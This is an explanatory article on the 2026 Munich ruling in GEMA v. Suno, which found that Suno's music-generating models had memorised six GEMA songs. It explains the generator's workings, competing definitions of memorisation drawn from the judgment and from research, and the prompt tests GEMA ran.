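# Memorisation of GEMA songs in Suno's music models and in their outputs

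## The six songs, the dispute and how Suno's generator works

*GEMA v. Suno* is a German copyright case about whether a music-generating AI model contains copies of the songs its developer trained it on. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued the US company Suno in January 2025 over six well-known pop songs. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It found that two versions of Suno's model, v3.5 and v4, had memorised the songs, meaning that the songs' content remained in the model's parameters after training. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to a prompt. The court also found that recordings the model generated reproduced the songs.

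German lawyers cite the judgment as LG München I (2026), where LG stands for *Landgericht* (regional court). It has more than 200 numbered paragraphs and is the main public source on both the technology and the evidence. German judgments conventionally state undisputed facts directly and put disputed claims in reported speech, so readers can usually tell them apart. Most of the following description of Suno's system comes from paragraphs 9 to 25, which contain facts both sides accept.

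### The parties and the songs

GEMA is a collecting society, which licenses music on its members' behalf and passes the fees on to them. It has around 103,000 members, according to King (2026), who covered the ruling for the trade publication JUVE Patent. GEMA's press release, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, states that in Germany the society also represents more than two million rights owners from around the world.

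Suno develops, runs and licenses a generator that turns a written request into a finished song. It released the first beta version in July 2023, and by May 2024 more than 10 million people had used it. Anyone who registers can make 10 songs a day for free for non-commercial use. A subscription costs $10 a month for 500 songs or $30 a month for 2,000, and both allow commercial use. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, have also sued Suno. King reports that Warner later agreed, at the end of 2025, to license its catalogue for new Suno models.

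The judgment hides some of the composers behind initials, but King gives their names.

| Song | Composers | What GEMA sued over | Disclosure and damages ordered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Kristina Bach | the music | yes |
| "Daddy Cool" | Frank Farian | the music | yes |
| "Rasputin" | Frank Farian, Fred Jay, George Reyam | the music | yes |
| "Big in Japan" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | the music | no |
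| "Forever Young" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | the music | no |
| "Mambo No. 5" | David Lubega, Christian Pletschacher | the music of the chorus | yes |

"Mambo No. 5" builds on an older instrumental by the bandleader Pérez Prado, and Lubega (who performs as Lou Bega) and Pletschacher wrote the chorus. GEMA relied only on their copyright as arrangers, so any resemblance outside the chorus is irrelevant to the case.

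GEMA asked for disclosure and damages on only four of the six songs, leaving out the two by the band Alphaville, most likely because a co-author's signature was missing. Between September 2024 and October 2025 GEMA had composers, or people acting for them, sign extra agreements that expressly covered the use of their music in AI systems. Mertens, a co-author of the Alphaville songs, did not sign. Under German law one co-author can demand, without the others, that an infringer stop, so the court could still issue a prohibition covering both songs. Their different treatment is unrelated to how well Suno's model had retained the music.

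### Music, lyrics and recordings

Copyright law treats the composition, lyrics and recording of a pop track separately. The composition, or musical work, consists of the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement. The lyrics are a work of their own. The recording is a particular performance captured in a studio, and its producer holds rights in it. A cover band that plays "Big in Japan" uses the composition and lyrics but not Alphaville's recording.

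GEMA sued only over the musical works. In paragraphs 143 and 144, LG München I noted that the claim left out the lyrics and that GEMA had filed the original recordings merely to illustrate the music. The relevant question is therefore whether the generator produced the tune and other composed elements when the prompt had specified none of them. The original lyrics in an output are not evidence that the model memorised them, because GEMA's testers had typed them into the generator. A voice that resembles Alphaville's singer is also irrelevant to the claim.

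Suno first argued that none of the six songs was original enough for copyright. Under EU law, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, expressing free creative choices. In music, those choices can lie in melody, rhythm, tempo, harmony, arrangement or instrumentation. Very simple sequences of notes and familiar rhythmic patterns are free for anyone to use. The judges listened to the songs, read expert reports from both sides and applied the test themselves, as people reasonably familiar with music. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert.

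The judges found all six songs original, and for most of them the decision does not look difficult. Suno's expert had conceded originality in parts of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool" and "Big in Japan". In "Forever Young", the judges pointed to a descending sequence of thirds that recurs with variations in all three sections.

Copying is harder to show for "Rasputin" because, as the court accepted, the second riff of its introduction and the second part of its verse clearly resemble a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim". The court still found the song protected because the composers had combined this material with a chorus that the folk song lacks, and the combination was new. An output that matched only the folk-song passages would therefore be weak evidence of copying from "Rasputin", while a match that included the chorus would be much stronger.

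### From recordings to parameters

Suno trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings. Excerpts would not have been enough, since they do not show how musical form develops over several minutes. Both sides accept that the six songs were in the training data. This is probably the most important agreed fact in the case, because nobody has to infer from the model's outputs that it was trained on songs such as "Daddy Cool". By Suno's account, it obtained the relevant training data only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. It used stream-ripping, which saves a stream as a permanent file, and bypassed a technical measure that YouTube uses against downloading.

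Suno then joined each recording to metadata such as the title, genre and lyrics, which it had collected from freely accessible websites. The court calls this package a bundle. The model learns from this pairing to associate certain words with certain sounds. According to paragraph 15, this kind of metadata is also used to call up the trained patterns when the model generates music. A user who enters a song's title, genre and lyrics is therefore supplying the same sort of information that accompanied the recording in training.

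Before training, Suno converted and formatted the files, extracted features from them and made spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. It divided the data into sets for training, validation and testing, and kept backup copies.

The next step turned the bundles into tokens, small units made only of numbers. For audio, this means cutting the signal into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and describing each one by its main features: loudness, timbre, spectral shape, brightness and whether it contains a voice. At one token per slice, a four-minute song comes to between 4,800 and 24,000 audio tokens. The conversion deliberately throws away fine detail, a kind of rounding called quantisation.

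Suno emphasised that loss, arguing that nobody could exactly reconstruct a passage of the original recording from such an abstraction. This may well be right about the recording, but GEMA did not sue over the recording. A tune can remain recognisable after a lot of rounding, just as it can over a bad phone line. Quantisation alone therefore does not settle whether the composition survived.

Suno then converted the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that capture what a token means and which other tokens it is close to. Training used these vectors to adjust a separate set of numbers, the parameters. These start out random, and training shifts them over many cycles and billions of calculations until the model performs its task well. Paragraph 18 describes the finished set as the embodiment of the model's "learned knowledge" (quotation marks in the original).

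According to the same paragraph, the model does not contain the original audio files as audio files. GEMA did not argue otherwise. The parties disagree about whether the model contains the six compositions in some other form or whether, as Suno maintained, its parameters hold only general patterns learned from millions of songs.

### From a prompt to a song

Suno's system contains two kinds of neural network, a transformer and a diffusion model. The court describes each of them and then refers to both together as "the model". In audio generation, a transformer often produces a sequence of tokens, which a diffusion model then turns into sound, but the court does not specify which part of the work each of Suno's networks does. Its description therefore does not show which network would hold a melody, if either does.

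A transformer works by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Its last layer has one neuron for every token it could possibly choose, and the more strongly a neuron responds, the more likely its token is to come next. A function called softmax turns these responses into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the response for token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

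where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there were only three candidates, with responses of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Given the same parameters, internal state and input, the network computes the same probabilities every time. A selection rule then uses these probabilities to choose a token. If the rule always takes the most likely candidate, the process remains fully predictable. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the second candidate in the example will come up about one time in four, and the rest of the song may then change, because every later prediction depends on what came before. The court wrote in paragraph 10 that this choice is the first step in the transformer that can bring chance into the output.

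A diffusion model starts from the opposite end, with noise. During training it receives audio to which the developer has added artificial noise, and it learns to tell the noise from the signal. In operation it repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how much of its input is noise.
2. It subtracts part of that estimate.
3. It passes on the slightly cleaner result.

The loop continues as long as the model detects a relevant level of noise. The estimate, like the transformer's probabilities, is deterministic. Diffusion generators normally start from random noise, which is usually why their results vary, but the judgment's account of Suno's model does not cover this.

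So the same prompt can produce different songs even though the parameters stay the same. GEMA described chance as a layer added after the model had run, altering an output that would otherwise be the same each time. Suno replied that its generator selects by probability in order to produce creative variety. Both descriptions fit the mechanism. In the transformer, at least, a random draw can only choose among options whose probabilities the parameters and the prompt have already fixed, which is why so much of the case depends on how much the prompt contributed.

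All this takes seconds for the user. The input page has fields for lyrics or a description, a musical style and a title. Users can also upload sample recordings, exclude styles or pick a male or female voice. Each request produces two recordings, which the user can play, share, publish or download.

Suno uses an outside provider with edge servers, powerful machines placed close to users around the world, so that songs start playing quickly. For users in Germany, the model itself is stored on edge servers in Germany. If its parameters contain a copy of "Forever Young", that copy is also in Germany, and German copyright law applies to it even though Suno did all of the training in the United States.

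### The proceedings and the orders

GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025. The claim followed on 21 January, a date the law firm CMS confirms in its case tracker, *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). GEMA says that Suno had not responded to repeated requests to license the works. GEMA added copying during training to the case on 21 October 2025.

At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the judges questioned a witness and had every original song and every disputed output played in the courtroom. Suno had until 7 April to file further pleadings. The court scheduled its judgment for 12 June, then moved it to 31 July.

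The core of the judgment is an injunction. Unless GEMA consents, Suno may not:

- copy the works in the United States in order to train a music-generating model;
- store them in Germany in the parameters of such a model;
- communicate them to the public in Germany by offering the model or an application that runs on it;
- copy and communicate to the public reworked versions of them, as it did with the outputs GEMA put in evidence.

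Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. The German court also ruled on copying in the United States, relying on a provision in Germany's law on collecting societies that lets a society bring all its claims against the same infringer before one court. The judges read this provision as covering infringements abroad. King reports that they then assessed the American copying under American law and rejected Suno's fair use defence.

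The word "reworked" in the last item reflects the injunction's term *Umgestaltungen*, meaning altered versions in which a listener can still recognise the original. GEMA's press release goes further, describing the generator's audio as "so similar as to be indistinguishable" from the original songs.

Suno must also disclose how extensively it used four of the songs and what it earned from doing so. For acts in Germany, the disclosure must cover the period from 1 July 2023, the month of the beta release. The court declared Suno liable for damages on the same four songs but set no amount, because GEMA needs the disclosure to calculate it. Suno must also pay €5,049.70 in pre-litigation legal fees plus the costs of the case. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may announce it in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

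The court dismissed GEMA's claim that Suno had made the works available to the public in the strict sense, meaning that people could access them wherever and whenever they liked. It instead granted GEMA's fallback claim, under the broader right of communication to the public. CMS's summary wrongly names the making-available right as the one Suno infringed.

The judgment is titled *Endurteil*, literally "final judgment", which means that it concludes the case before this court. It gains binding finality, which German law calls *Rechtskraft*, only when no ordinary appeal is left. Until then, the losing side can appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. GEMA may be able to enforce the ruling sooner. King wrote on the day of the ruling that it was not yet enforceable, but the court allowed provisional enforcement if GEMA first provides security of €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions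 and separate sums for the other orders.

Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it would consider all its options, including an appeal, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Coverage up to early December 2026 does not seem to mention an appeal or a decision to accept the judgment. Under German procedure, a party has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment. A machine-translated English copy, Munich Regional Court I (2026), has a print date of 7 September 2026, so the written text existed by then and the month has very probably run out. If so, either an appeal is pending or the judgment has become final. An appeal seems more likely, given what is at stake for Suno, but that is a guess.

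In a related case in November 2025, the same court held that OpenAI had stored and reproduced song lyrics belonging to GEMA's members. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a note of 19 August by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, listed that appeal as still pending. The higher court may therefore rule on memorised lyrics before it hears an argument about memorised music.

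## What it means for a music model to memorise a song

GEMA, Suno and the court each defined memorisation differently, and part of the dispute over the six songs is about what the word means. GEMA and Suno both treated memorisation as a state of the model and regurgitation as something that happens in its outputs. They disagreed about how closely an output has to match a song and what a looser match can prove.

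### The definitions in the judgment

Under GEMA's definition in paragraph 32, a model has memorised specific training data if its parameters fix information about those data so that it can reproduce all or part of them in its outputs. Regurgitation concerns only the output, which copies all or part of something in the training data. For GEMA, an output that is "sufficiently similar" to the training input is enough. GEMA also claimed, as a matter of fact, that the six works were in the model complete and unaltered, a much stronger claim than its definition required.

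In paragraph 68, Suno defined memorisation as a process in which parts of a model specialise in recognising a particular training example by its characteristics and learn the matching response by heart. Suno added that recognising an example does not necessarily mean storing it. It defined regurgitation narrowly, as the output of an exact copy of a training example, and introduced the broader term "memorisation effects" to also cover outputs that merely resemble particular training data. Suno argued that GEMA had not shown any regurgitation and that memorisation effects do not prove memorisation. GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effects".

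An audio model can hardly ever meet Suno's definition of regurgitation. Suno argued that turning sound into tokens rules out exact reconstruction. If so, its generator could never regurgitate a song under this definition, however faithfully it reproduced the tune. Suno's underlying point is still fair, because two pieces of music can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

In paragraph 243 of the Suno judgment, the court said that memorisation requires a *vollständige Übernahme*, a complete taking-over, of training data into the model's parameters. PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the court's 2025 ruling against OpenAI, contains the same phrase. In the Suno judgment, the court explained that "complete" does not refer to quantity. The model must have taken over at least part of the content of a training example, rather than mere information such as patterns and correlations.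 That part need not be an exact copy. In paragraph 260, the court put the question more simply as whether the six songs are recognisably memorised.

A melody is itself a pattern of pitches and durations, so the distinction between content and patterns makes most sense as one between the specific and the general. How disco bass lines usually move is general knowledge drawn from thousands of recordings, but a model that can produce the tune of "Daddy Cool" without being given it has learned something about one composition.

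### The definitions researchers use

The same idea of specificity appears in an essay that the court cited, written to give lawyers a precise definition. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, a model has memorised a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model:

- an exact or nearly exact copy
- of a substantial portion
- of that particular piece of data.

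A model has memorised a song if such a copy can be reconstructed from it by any method, including one nobody has tried. Regurgitation is when the model generates such a copy in response to a prompt, whatever the user intended. If the user was trying to get the copy, it is also extraction. A model can therefore have memorised a song that it never regurgitates. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans even though Google permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews.

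This definition is close to GEMA's. Like Suno's, it separates the model from its behaviour, but it does not require an exact copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann expect the test of similarity to differ between text, images and music, and ask only that people use the same test for the output and the model. They also warn that the terminology is still changing, so neither party could claim that its vocabulary was settled.

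Experiments need a narrower meaning of memorisation that researchers can measure. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports an early and influential experiment, which GEMA says should have alerted Suno to the problem. The team ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with no meaningful input and checked 1,800 candidate passages by hand against the internet. About 600 were verbatim training text. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), Carlini stresses that this number is a minimum. The team wanted to demonstrate a privacy risk and had little reason to keep searching once it had done so.

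*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. *Extractable memorisation* means that someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce some of it. *Discoverable memorisation* means that the model reproduces a training example when prompted with part of the training data, usually the beginning of the same passage. Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), treats discoverable memorisation as a loose upper bound on what a model has memorised and the results of extraction attacks as a loose lower bound. The terms are not used consistently, and *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) uses "extractable" for the test that starts from a training passage.

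GEMA's method looks more like a test of discoverable memorisation, since lyrics, titles and genres were part of the training bundles. But in the usual text experiment, the prompt and the target are two halves of one passage, while GEMA's prompts contained no music. In a closer precedent, researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz", which was part of a training photo's caption, and got back a slightly grainy copy of that photo.

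Lyrics give a model more information about a tune than a name gives it about a photo, since they fix the number of syllables and suggest where the stresses fall. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a study of attribution in music generation, calls lyrics "an unusually precise condition". A major dispute in the case was how much of a melody the lyrics determine.

### Memorisation as a probability

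The standard test of discoverable memorisation gives a yes-or-no answer. The tester makes the model always choose its most likely next token and checks whether the output matches the training text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss memorised text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B correctly continued a training passage for 36 tokens and then went wrong, because it ranked the correct next token second. When the model instead drew at random from its 40 most likely tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

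Probabilistic extraction measures this chance. Suppose a training example $z$ consists of a prompt of $a$ tokens followed by a target of $j$ tokens. The probability that the model produces the target exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model got all the earlier ones right:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

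If someone enters the same prompt $n$ times, the chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p_z)^n$. To have at least a probability $p$ of one success, the number of attempts must satisfy

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \geq p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

The following table applies these formulas to a target of 50 tokens, a common length in such experiments, assuming for simplicity that every token has the same probability.

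| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole target | Attempts for a 90% chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 3 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 29 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 446 |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 trillion | about 2,600 trillion |

Small differences in the probability the model assigns to each token determine whether it generates a passage almost at once or only after hundreds of attempts. The model practically never reproduces a long passage exactly unless these probabilities are unusually high throughout, so a long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation.

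Hayes and colleagues also checked how often a model reproduces text by chance. They compared emails from the training data of a smaller Pythia model with emails that were not in that data. With up to 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the email for 4.4% of the training emails, but for only 0.3% of the others. An equivalent check for music would enter the lyrics of songs that were not in the training data and count how often the generator produced their melodies anyway.

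The application most relevant to copyright is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which measured $p_z$ throughout 200 books in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. It counted a 50-token target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely, and it produced nearly the whole text of the first *Harry Potter* book when given only the opening words. Memorisation therefore has to be established for each work and each model. Evidence about "Rasputin" in Suno's v4 would be of little use for judging another song, or another version of the model.

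Calculating $p_z$ requires the model's internal probabilities. Cooper and colleagues had these because their models were open. GEMA's testers had only Suno's website, where all an outsider can do is repeat a prompt and count the matches. With music, they also have to decide what counts as a match.

Some researchers doubt that any of these tests can be of much use to a court. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for copyright infringement. They also point out that testers always supply some information themselves. For instance, an experimenter extracts passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages of it. This is a good reason to check what the prompt contained, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the output, since one passage of *Gatsby* does not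 contain the next.

### What counts as a match

Text suits exact matching because it consists of discrete symbols, so researchers can check whether a model produced the same tokens in the same order. But they often allow small changes. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) notes that the technical report on Google's Gemma 3 counts a passage as approximately memorised if it is within a 10% edit distance of the original. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Hayes and colleagues define a similar version of probabilistic extraction, in which any output within a chosen distance of the target counts as a success.

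Exact matching quickly fails as a test for audio. At the token length the court described, 50 audio tokens cover between half a second and two and a half seconds, so a 30-second chorus takes 600 to 3,000 tokens. Even if the model gave every correct token a 99% probability, its chance of reproducing the whole chorus token for token would be about 0.24% with 600 tokens and less than one in ten trillion with 3,000. Most of the failed attempts might still sound like the same chorus. Two performances by the same band would also fail the test, because no two takes have identical loudness and timbre in every slice.

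The court concluded in paragraph 245 that quantisation also makes a 100% match hard to imagine for audio. It thought such a match unnecessary, because human senses can hardly perceive the lost detail. The court may have underestimated the loss in some audio systems, where it is audible, but even these systems can preserve a tune.

For images, the court pointed to a looser test that Carlini describes, in which two images match if the distance between their pixels is very small. The test is still deliberately strict, missing many images that a person would call copies so that its matches are beyond dispute. Using it, the researchers found 109 copies among 350,000 training images they had picked out as likely to be memorised. Carlini warns lawyers on both sides against treating such results as a general rate of memorisation.

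Music has no equivalent standard test. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers of music models measure memorisation at all. The methods that do exist look for different things, and only some of them are relevant to a claim about compositions:

- **The sound of a recording.** One method compares mel spectrograms, which are spectrograms scaled to the way people hear pitch. Another hides inaudible watermarks in training audio and checks whether they turn up in outputs. Both can reveal that a model has retained a recording, but a match in sound need not mean a match in melody.
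- **The identity of a song.** Some researchers use software for recognising cover versions, which has to ignore differences in voice and instrumentation. The developers of the open song generator YuE tested it this way.
- **The melody.** *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a paper on generating written music, treats melodies as strings of symbols and subtracts their error rate from 1. If 3 notes out of 20 are wrong, the similarity is 85%.

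The court relied on *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which combined automatic scores for melody, rhythm, harmony and other features with human ratings. This is a reasonable approach for compositions, but it leaves open how high a score must be to count as memorisation. The judges compared the songs and outputs by ear, which gives no numerical threshold for when they would have stopped recognising a song.

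### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Suppose an output shares only a **chord progression** with "Forever Young". Thousands of pop songs use the same few progressions, so the model could have learned it from any of them. The match does not point to a specific piece of training data, which both GEMA's definition and Cooper and Grimmelmann's require. Under the court's definition, it is a mere pattern. Suno's explanation that its model learns general statistical regularities is the better one in this case.

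*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* offers a practical way to detect such cases. It counts a generated song as memorised only if its melody is extremely close to one training melody and clearly further from all the others. A stock phrase does not count because it is close to many training melodies. However, the rule may miss copies of famous songs for the same reason. If the training data include several versions of "Forever Young", an output that copies it will also be close to several training melodies. Suno acknowledged that training data can contain different versions of the same work, so anyone applying the rule to its models would first have to group those versions together.

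A **genre imitation** can be much more striking without involving memorisation of a song. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is unmistakable, but no training image shows that scene, so the model must have combined things it had learned separately. The musical equivalent would be a new synth-pop song that sounds like Alphaville. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of how song generators represent artists, distinguishes this kind of artist-level imitation from song-level replication. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the pictures may still raise copyright questions, but those questions are not about memorisation.

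The definitions give different answers when a model outputs the same melody in a new arrangement, such as the tune of "Big in Japan" played by a string quartet at half speed. Suno would call this a memorisation effect at most, since it is far from an exact copy. For GEMA and the court, it could count as memorisation because the model has reproduced part of the song's content. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the answer depends on what the "piece of training data" is. The output is not a nearly exact copy of the recording Suno used, but it may be a nearly exact copy of the melody in that recording. Comparing melodies seems the right choice because GEMA sued only over compositions, and a model that learned the tune from a cover version would still have learned the composers' tune.

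A melody that appears **once in several hundred attempts** can be memorised too. In the table above, even a passage with a 0.5% chance of appearing is far more probable than the alternatives. The court likewise held that memorisation does not depend on the same prompt always producing the same output. Luck is hard to rule out, though, particularly when the match is only approximate. Suppose that an unmemorised but simple melody has a 0.1% chance of turning up in any one output. The chance of seeing it at least once in 200 attempts is about 18%. A single hit among hundreds of outputs is therefore weak evidence for a short phrase, but stronger evidence for a long and distinctive chorus, which is very unlikely to appear by chance even in hundreds of attempts.

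The practical consequences of a match also depend on how often it appears. Cooper and colleagues treat their 0.1% threshold as a scientific one and suggest that copyright law may need a different threshold, because a copy that takes thousands of prompts to produce poses a limited risk in practice. They add that a low probability of an exact match can be misleading. In later work, they could often extract a nearly verbatim version of such passages in a single attempt. The same is probably true of music, because a copy of a song can differ slightly from the original in far more ways than a copy of a text can.

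The last case is **a song the user uploaded**. If a user uploads a recording of "Mambo No. 5" and receives something very like it, the output is not evidence of memorisation under any of these definitions, because the melody could have come from the upload. But if the user uploads only the first ten seconds and the generator continues with the correct chorus, the chorus must have come from somewhere else. That would be the closest musical equivalent of the standard test for text.

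## The tests GEMA ran on Suno

For each of the six songs, GEMA's testers gave Suno's generator the original lyrics, the title and a short description of the style, but no music. The testers were GEMA employees and people from its law firm, and they used v3.5 and v4 of the model. In paragraph 26, LG München I records all this as undisputed. It also records as undisputed that Suno's generator produced the recordings GEMA filed, so GEMA did not have to prove that they were genuine.

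The tests resembled an experiment in that the testers repeated the same input. But GEMA ran them and reported the results to win a lawsuit, not to measure how often the model reproduces songs.

### The prompts

| Song | Style label | Identical prompts | Recordings, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
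| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **338** | **676** |

Schlager is a genre of catchy, sentimental German pop. Each label suits the original song and so narrows the range of likely results, but thousands of other songs would fit it equally well. GEMA entered the same label for both Alphaville songs, yet the court found "Big in Japan" recognisable in one output and "Forever Young" in the other. The difference must therefore have come from the lyrics and title. Whether lyrics can dictate a melody was a separate dispute.

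The prompts contained no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno nevertheless described them as complex, partly because they included what it called detailed structural instructions. The court did not explain what these were. Suno may have meant labels such as "verse" and "chorus", which its users often add to mark the parts of a lyric. Such labels would mark where a chorus begins without specifying its music.

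Suno also argued that the outputs resulted from GEMA's "iteratively refined" contributions. This is hard to reconcile with the agreed fact that the prompts for each song were identical. Refining a prompt means changing it in response to the last result, for example by asking for a slower chorus, but GEMA's testers entered the same prompt again. Repetition makes a given output more likely to appear at least once, but, as the court noted in paragraph 252, it doesn't change the generator's probabilities.

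The judgment gives no dates for the individual tests. GEMA's warning letter of 17 January 2025 included a password-protected link to the disputed audio, so the testers had made those recordings by then. Suno said the attempts went on for months.

### The other 3,441 prompts

Suno filed an analysis of GEMA's prompts, presumably compiled from its own server records, which gave a total of 3,779. The 338 prompts for the six songs make up about 9% of these. Suno cited the total to argue that GEMA had deliberately provoked the similarities with thousands of complex prompts. The court called this "simply wrong" and treated the other 3,441 prompts, which concerned other works, as irrelevant.

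The court was right to set aside the prompts about other songs when deciding whether the model had memorised "Rasputin", since they could not have influenced the "Rasputin" output. They would matter for assessing how GEMA chose these six songs. The court did not say how many songs the other prompts covered or how often they succeeded. GEMA did file some outputs for songs outside the lawsuit. The German broadcaster DW mentions one such song, Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady", among those GEMA used to demonstrate the problem.

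GEMA may therefore have tried dozens of songs and sued over the ones that worked best. That would be a sensible way to prepare a lawsuit, but the six successes would then be little evidence of what share of GEMA's repertoire the model had memorised. Suno asked why, if its model stored only a small part of its training data, that part should happen to include these six songs. GEMA could have chosen them because the model had memorised them. The court held that GEMA did not have to explain this.

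### The exhibits

In German civil cases, exhibits from the claimant (*Kläger*) usually carry the letter K and those from the defendant (*Beklagte*) the letter B. These are the exhibits most relevant to memorisation:

| Exhibit | Contents |
|---|---|
| K 1 | Recordings of the six original songs |
| K 2 | Copies of the prompts |
| K 3 | One generated recording for each song |
| K 25, K 56, K 57, K 67, K 68 | Reports by GEMA's private experts on the music |
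| K 33, K 35.1 to K 35.5, K 52 | Research papers on memorisation |
| K 37, K 38 | Outputs for songs outside the lawsuit |
| B 4 | Suno's analysis of GEMA's prompts |
| B 33 | Carlini's essay on copyright and memorisation |
| B 40a | A technical report commissioned by Suno |
| B 57, B 61 | Suno's transcription of the music and its private expert's report |

K 3 is the main evidence. It contains only six recordings, which GEMA selected from the roughly 676 that the prompts would have produced. The court thought one output per song was enough.

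GEMA tested two versions of the model, v3.5 and v4, and the court found that both had memorised all six songs. That makes twelve combinations of song and version, but each of the six recordings in K 3 can come from only one version, so they can directly demonstrate at most six combinations. The judgment does not seem to specify which version made which recording, or how many of the 338 prompts went to each version. The court may have had this information, since the copies of the prompts include screenshots of Suno's input page. It is also plausible that two successive versions trained on the same songs would both retain them, but the six recordings alone cannot establish this.

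Among the private experts' reports, GEMA's K 68 contains the fullest transcriptions and sets out the notes of the original and the output for comparison. Suno's transcriptions differed from these only in places, so the two sides largely agreed on which notes the outputs contained and argued mainly about how much the differences mattered. GEMA filed its arguments on recognisability on 3 March 2026, six days before the hearing, and Suno objected that this was too late. The court admitted them because Suno had time to respond afterwards and the case was not delayed further.

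Most of the research papers are about language models, including models that write computer code. They support the general claim that generative models can memorise training data, but contain no evidence about GEMA's six outputs. *Bob's Confetti* (K 33) is the closest to the case because it tested Suno's generator. Suno itself had filed the Carlini essay that the court cited on inexact matches.

At the March hearing, the judges heard the twelve recordings in K 1 and K 3. Paragraph 108 mentions only the playing of these filed recordings, although DW's description of the proceedings could suggest that GEMA prompted the generator in front of the judges. The judges knew which recording was the original and which was the output. A psychologist would probably have wanted a blind test, in which listeners hear an output and name the song without being told what to expect. But every output contained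 the original lyrics, so listeners could have identified "Daddy Cool" from the words alone. A fair blind test would have needed versions without them.

The only witness at the hearing was a former manager of Frank Farian, called to establish who had composed "Daddy Cool" and who could sign for Farian after his death. GEMA did not need testimony from the people who had entered the prompts, because Suno accepted how the recordings had come about. The court issued three confidentiality orders before the hearing, so some of what the parties filed may never become public.

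### What the counts measure

The number 176 has attracted the most attention in the case. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, a marketing trade press article, reported that producing the disputed "Atemlos" output "took 176 identical prompts". A reader could easily conclude that the generator reproduces "Atemlos" once in every 176 attempts and "Mambo No. 5" once in every four.

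The counts do not support this conclusion, because they give the number of attempts without the number of successes. GEMA said that its other prompts for the six songs had also produced infringing outputs and that it had picked the one that documented the infringement most strikingly. If so, the success rate in the tests was higher than 1 in 176, perhaps much higher. With two recordings per prompt, the "Atemlos" output was one of about 352, and anywhere from 1 to 352 of those could have reproduced the song.

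Suno disputed GEMA's claim about the other outputs in detail, and GEMA never filed them. This was part of the reason GEMA lost its claim on the making-available right. In paragraph 316, the court reasoned that a user who might need to enter the same prompt up to 176 times cannot get a song at will. According to Simmons & Simmons, GEMA documented the most similar outputs to demonstrate a pattern of consistent infringement. But GEMA filed only one output for each song, which cannot show consistency.

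Suno could also have settled the matter by listening to the rest of the outputs and counting, unless the testers had deleted their recordings. It keeps finished outputs on its servers and had already gone through GEMA's prompts. The judgment mentions no such count from either side.

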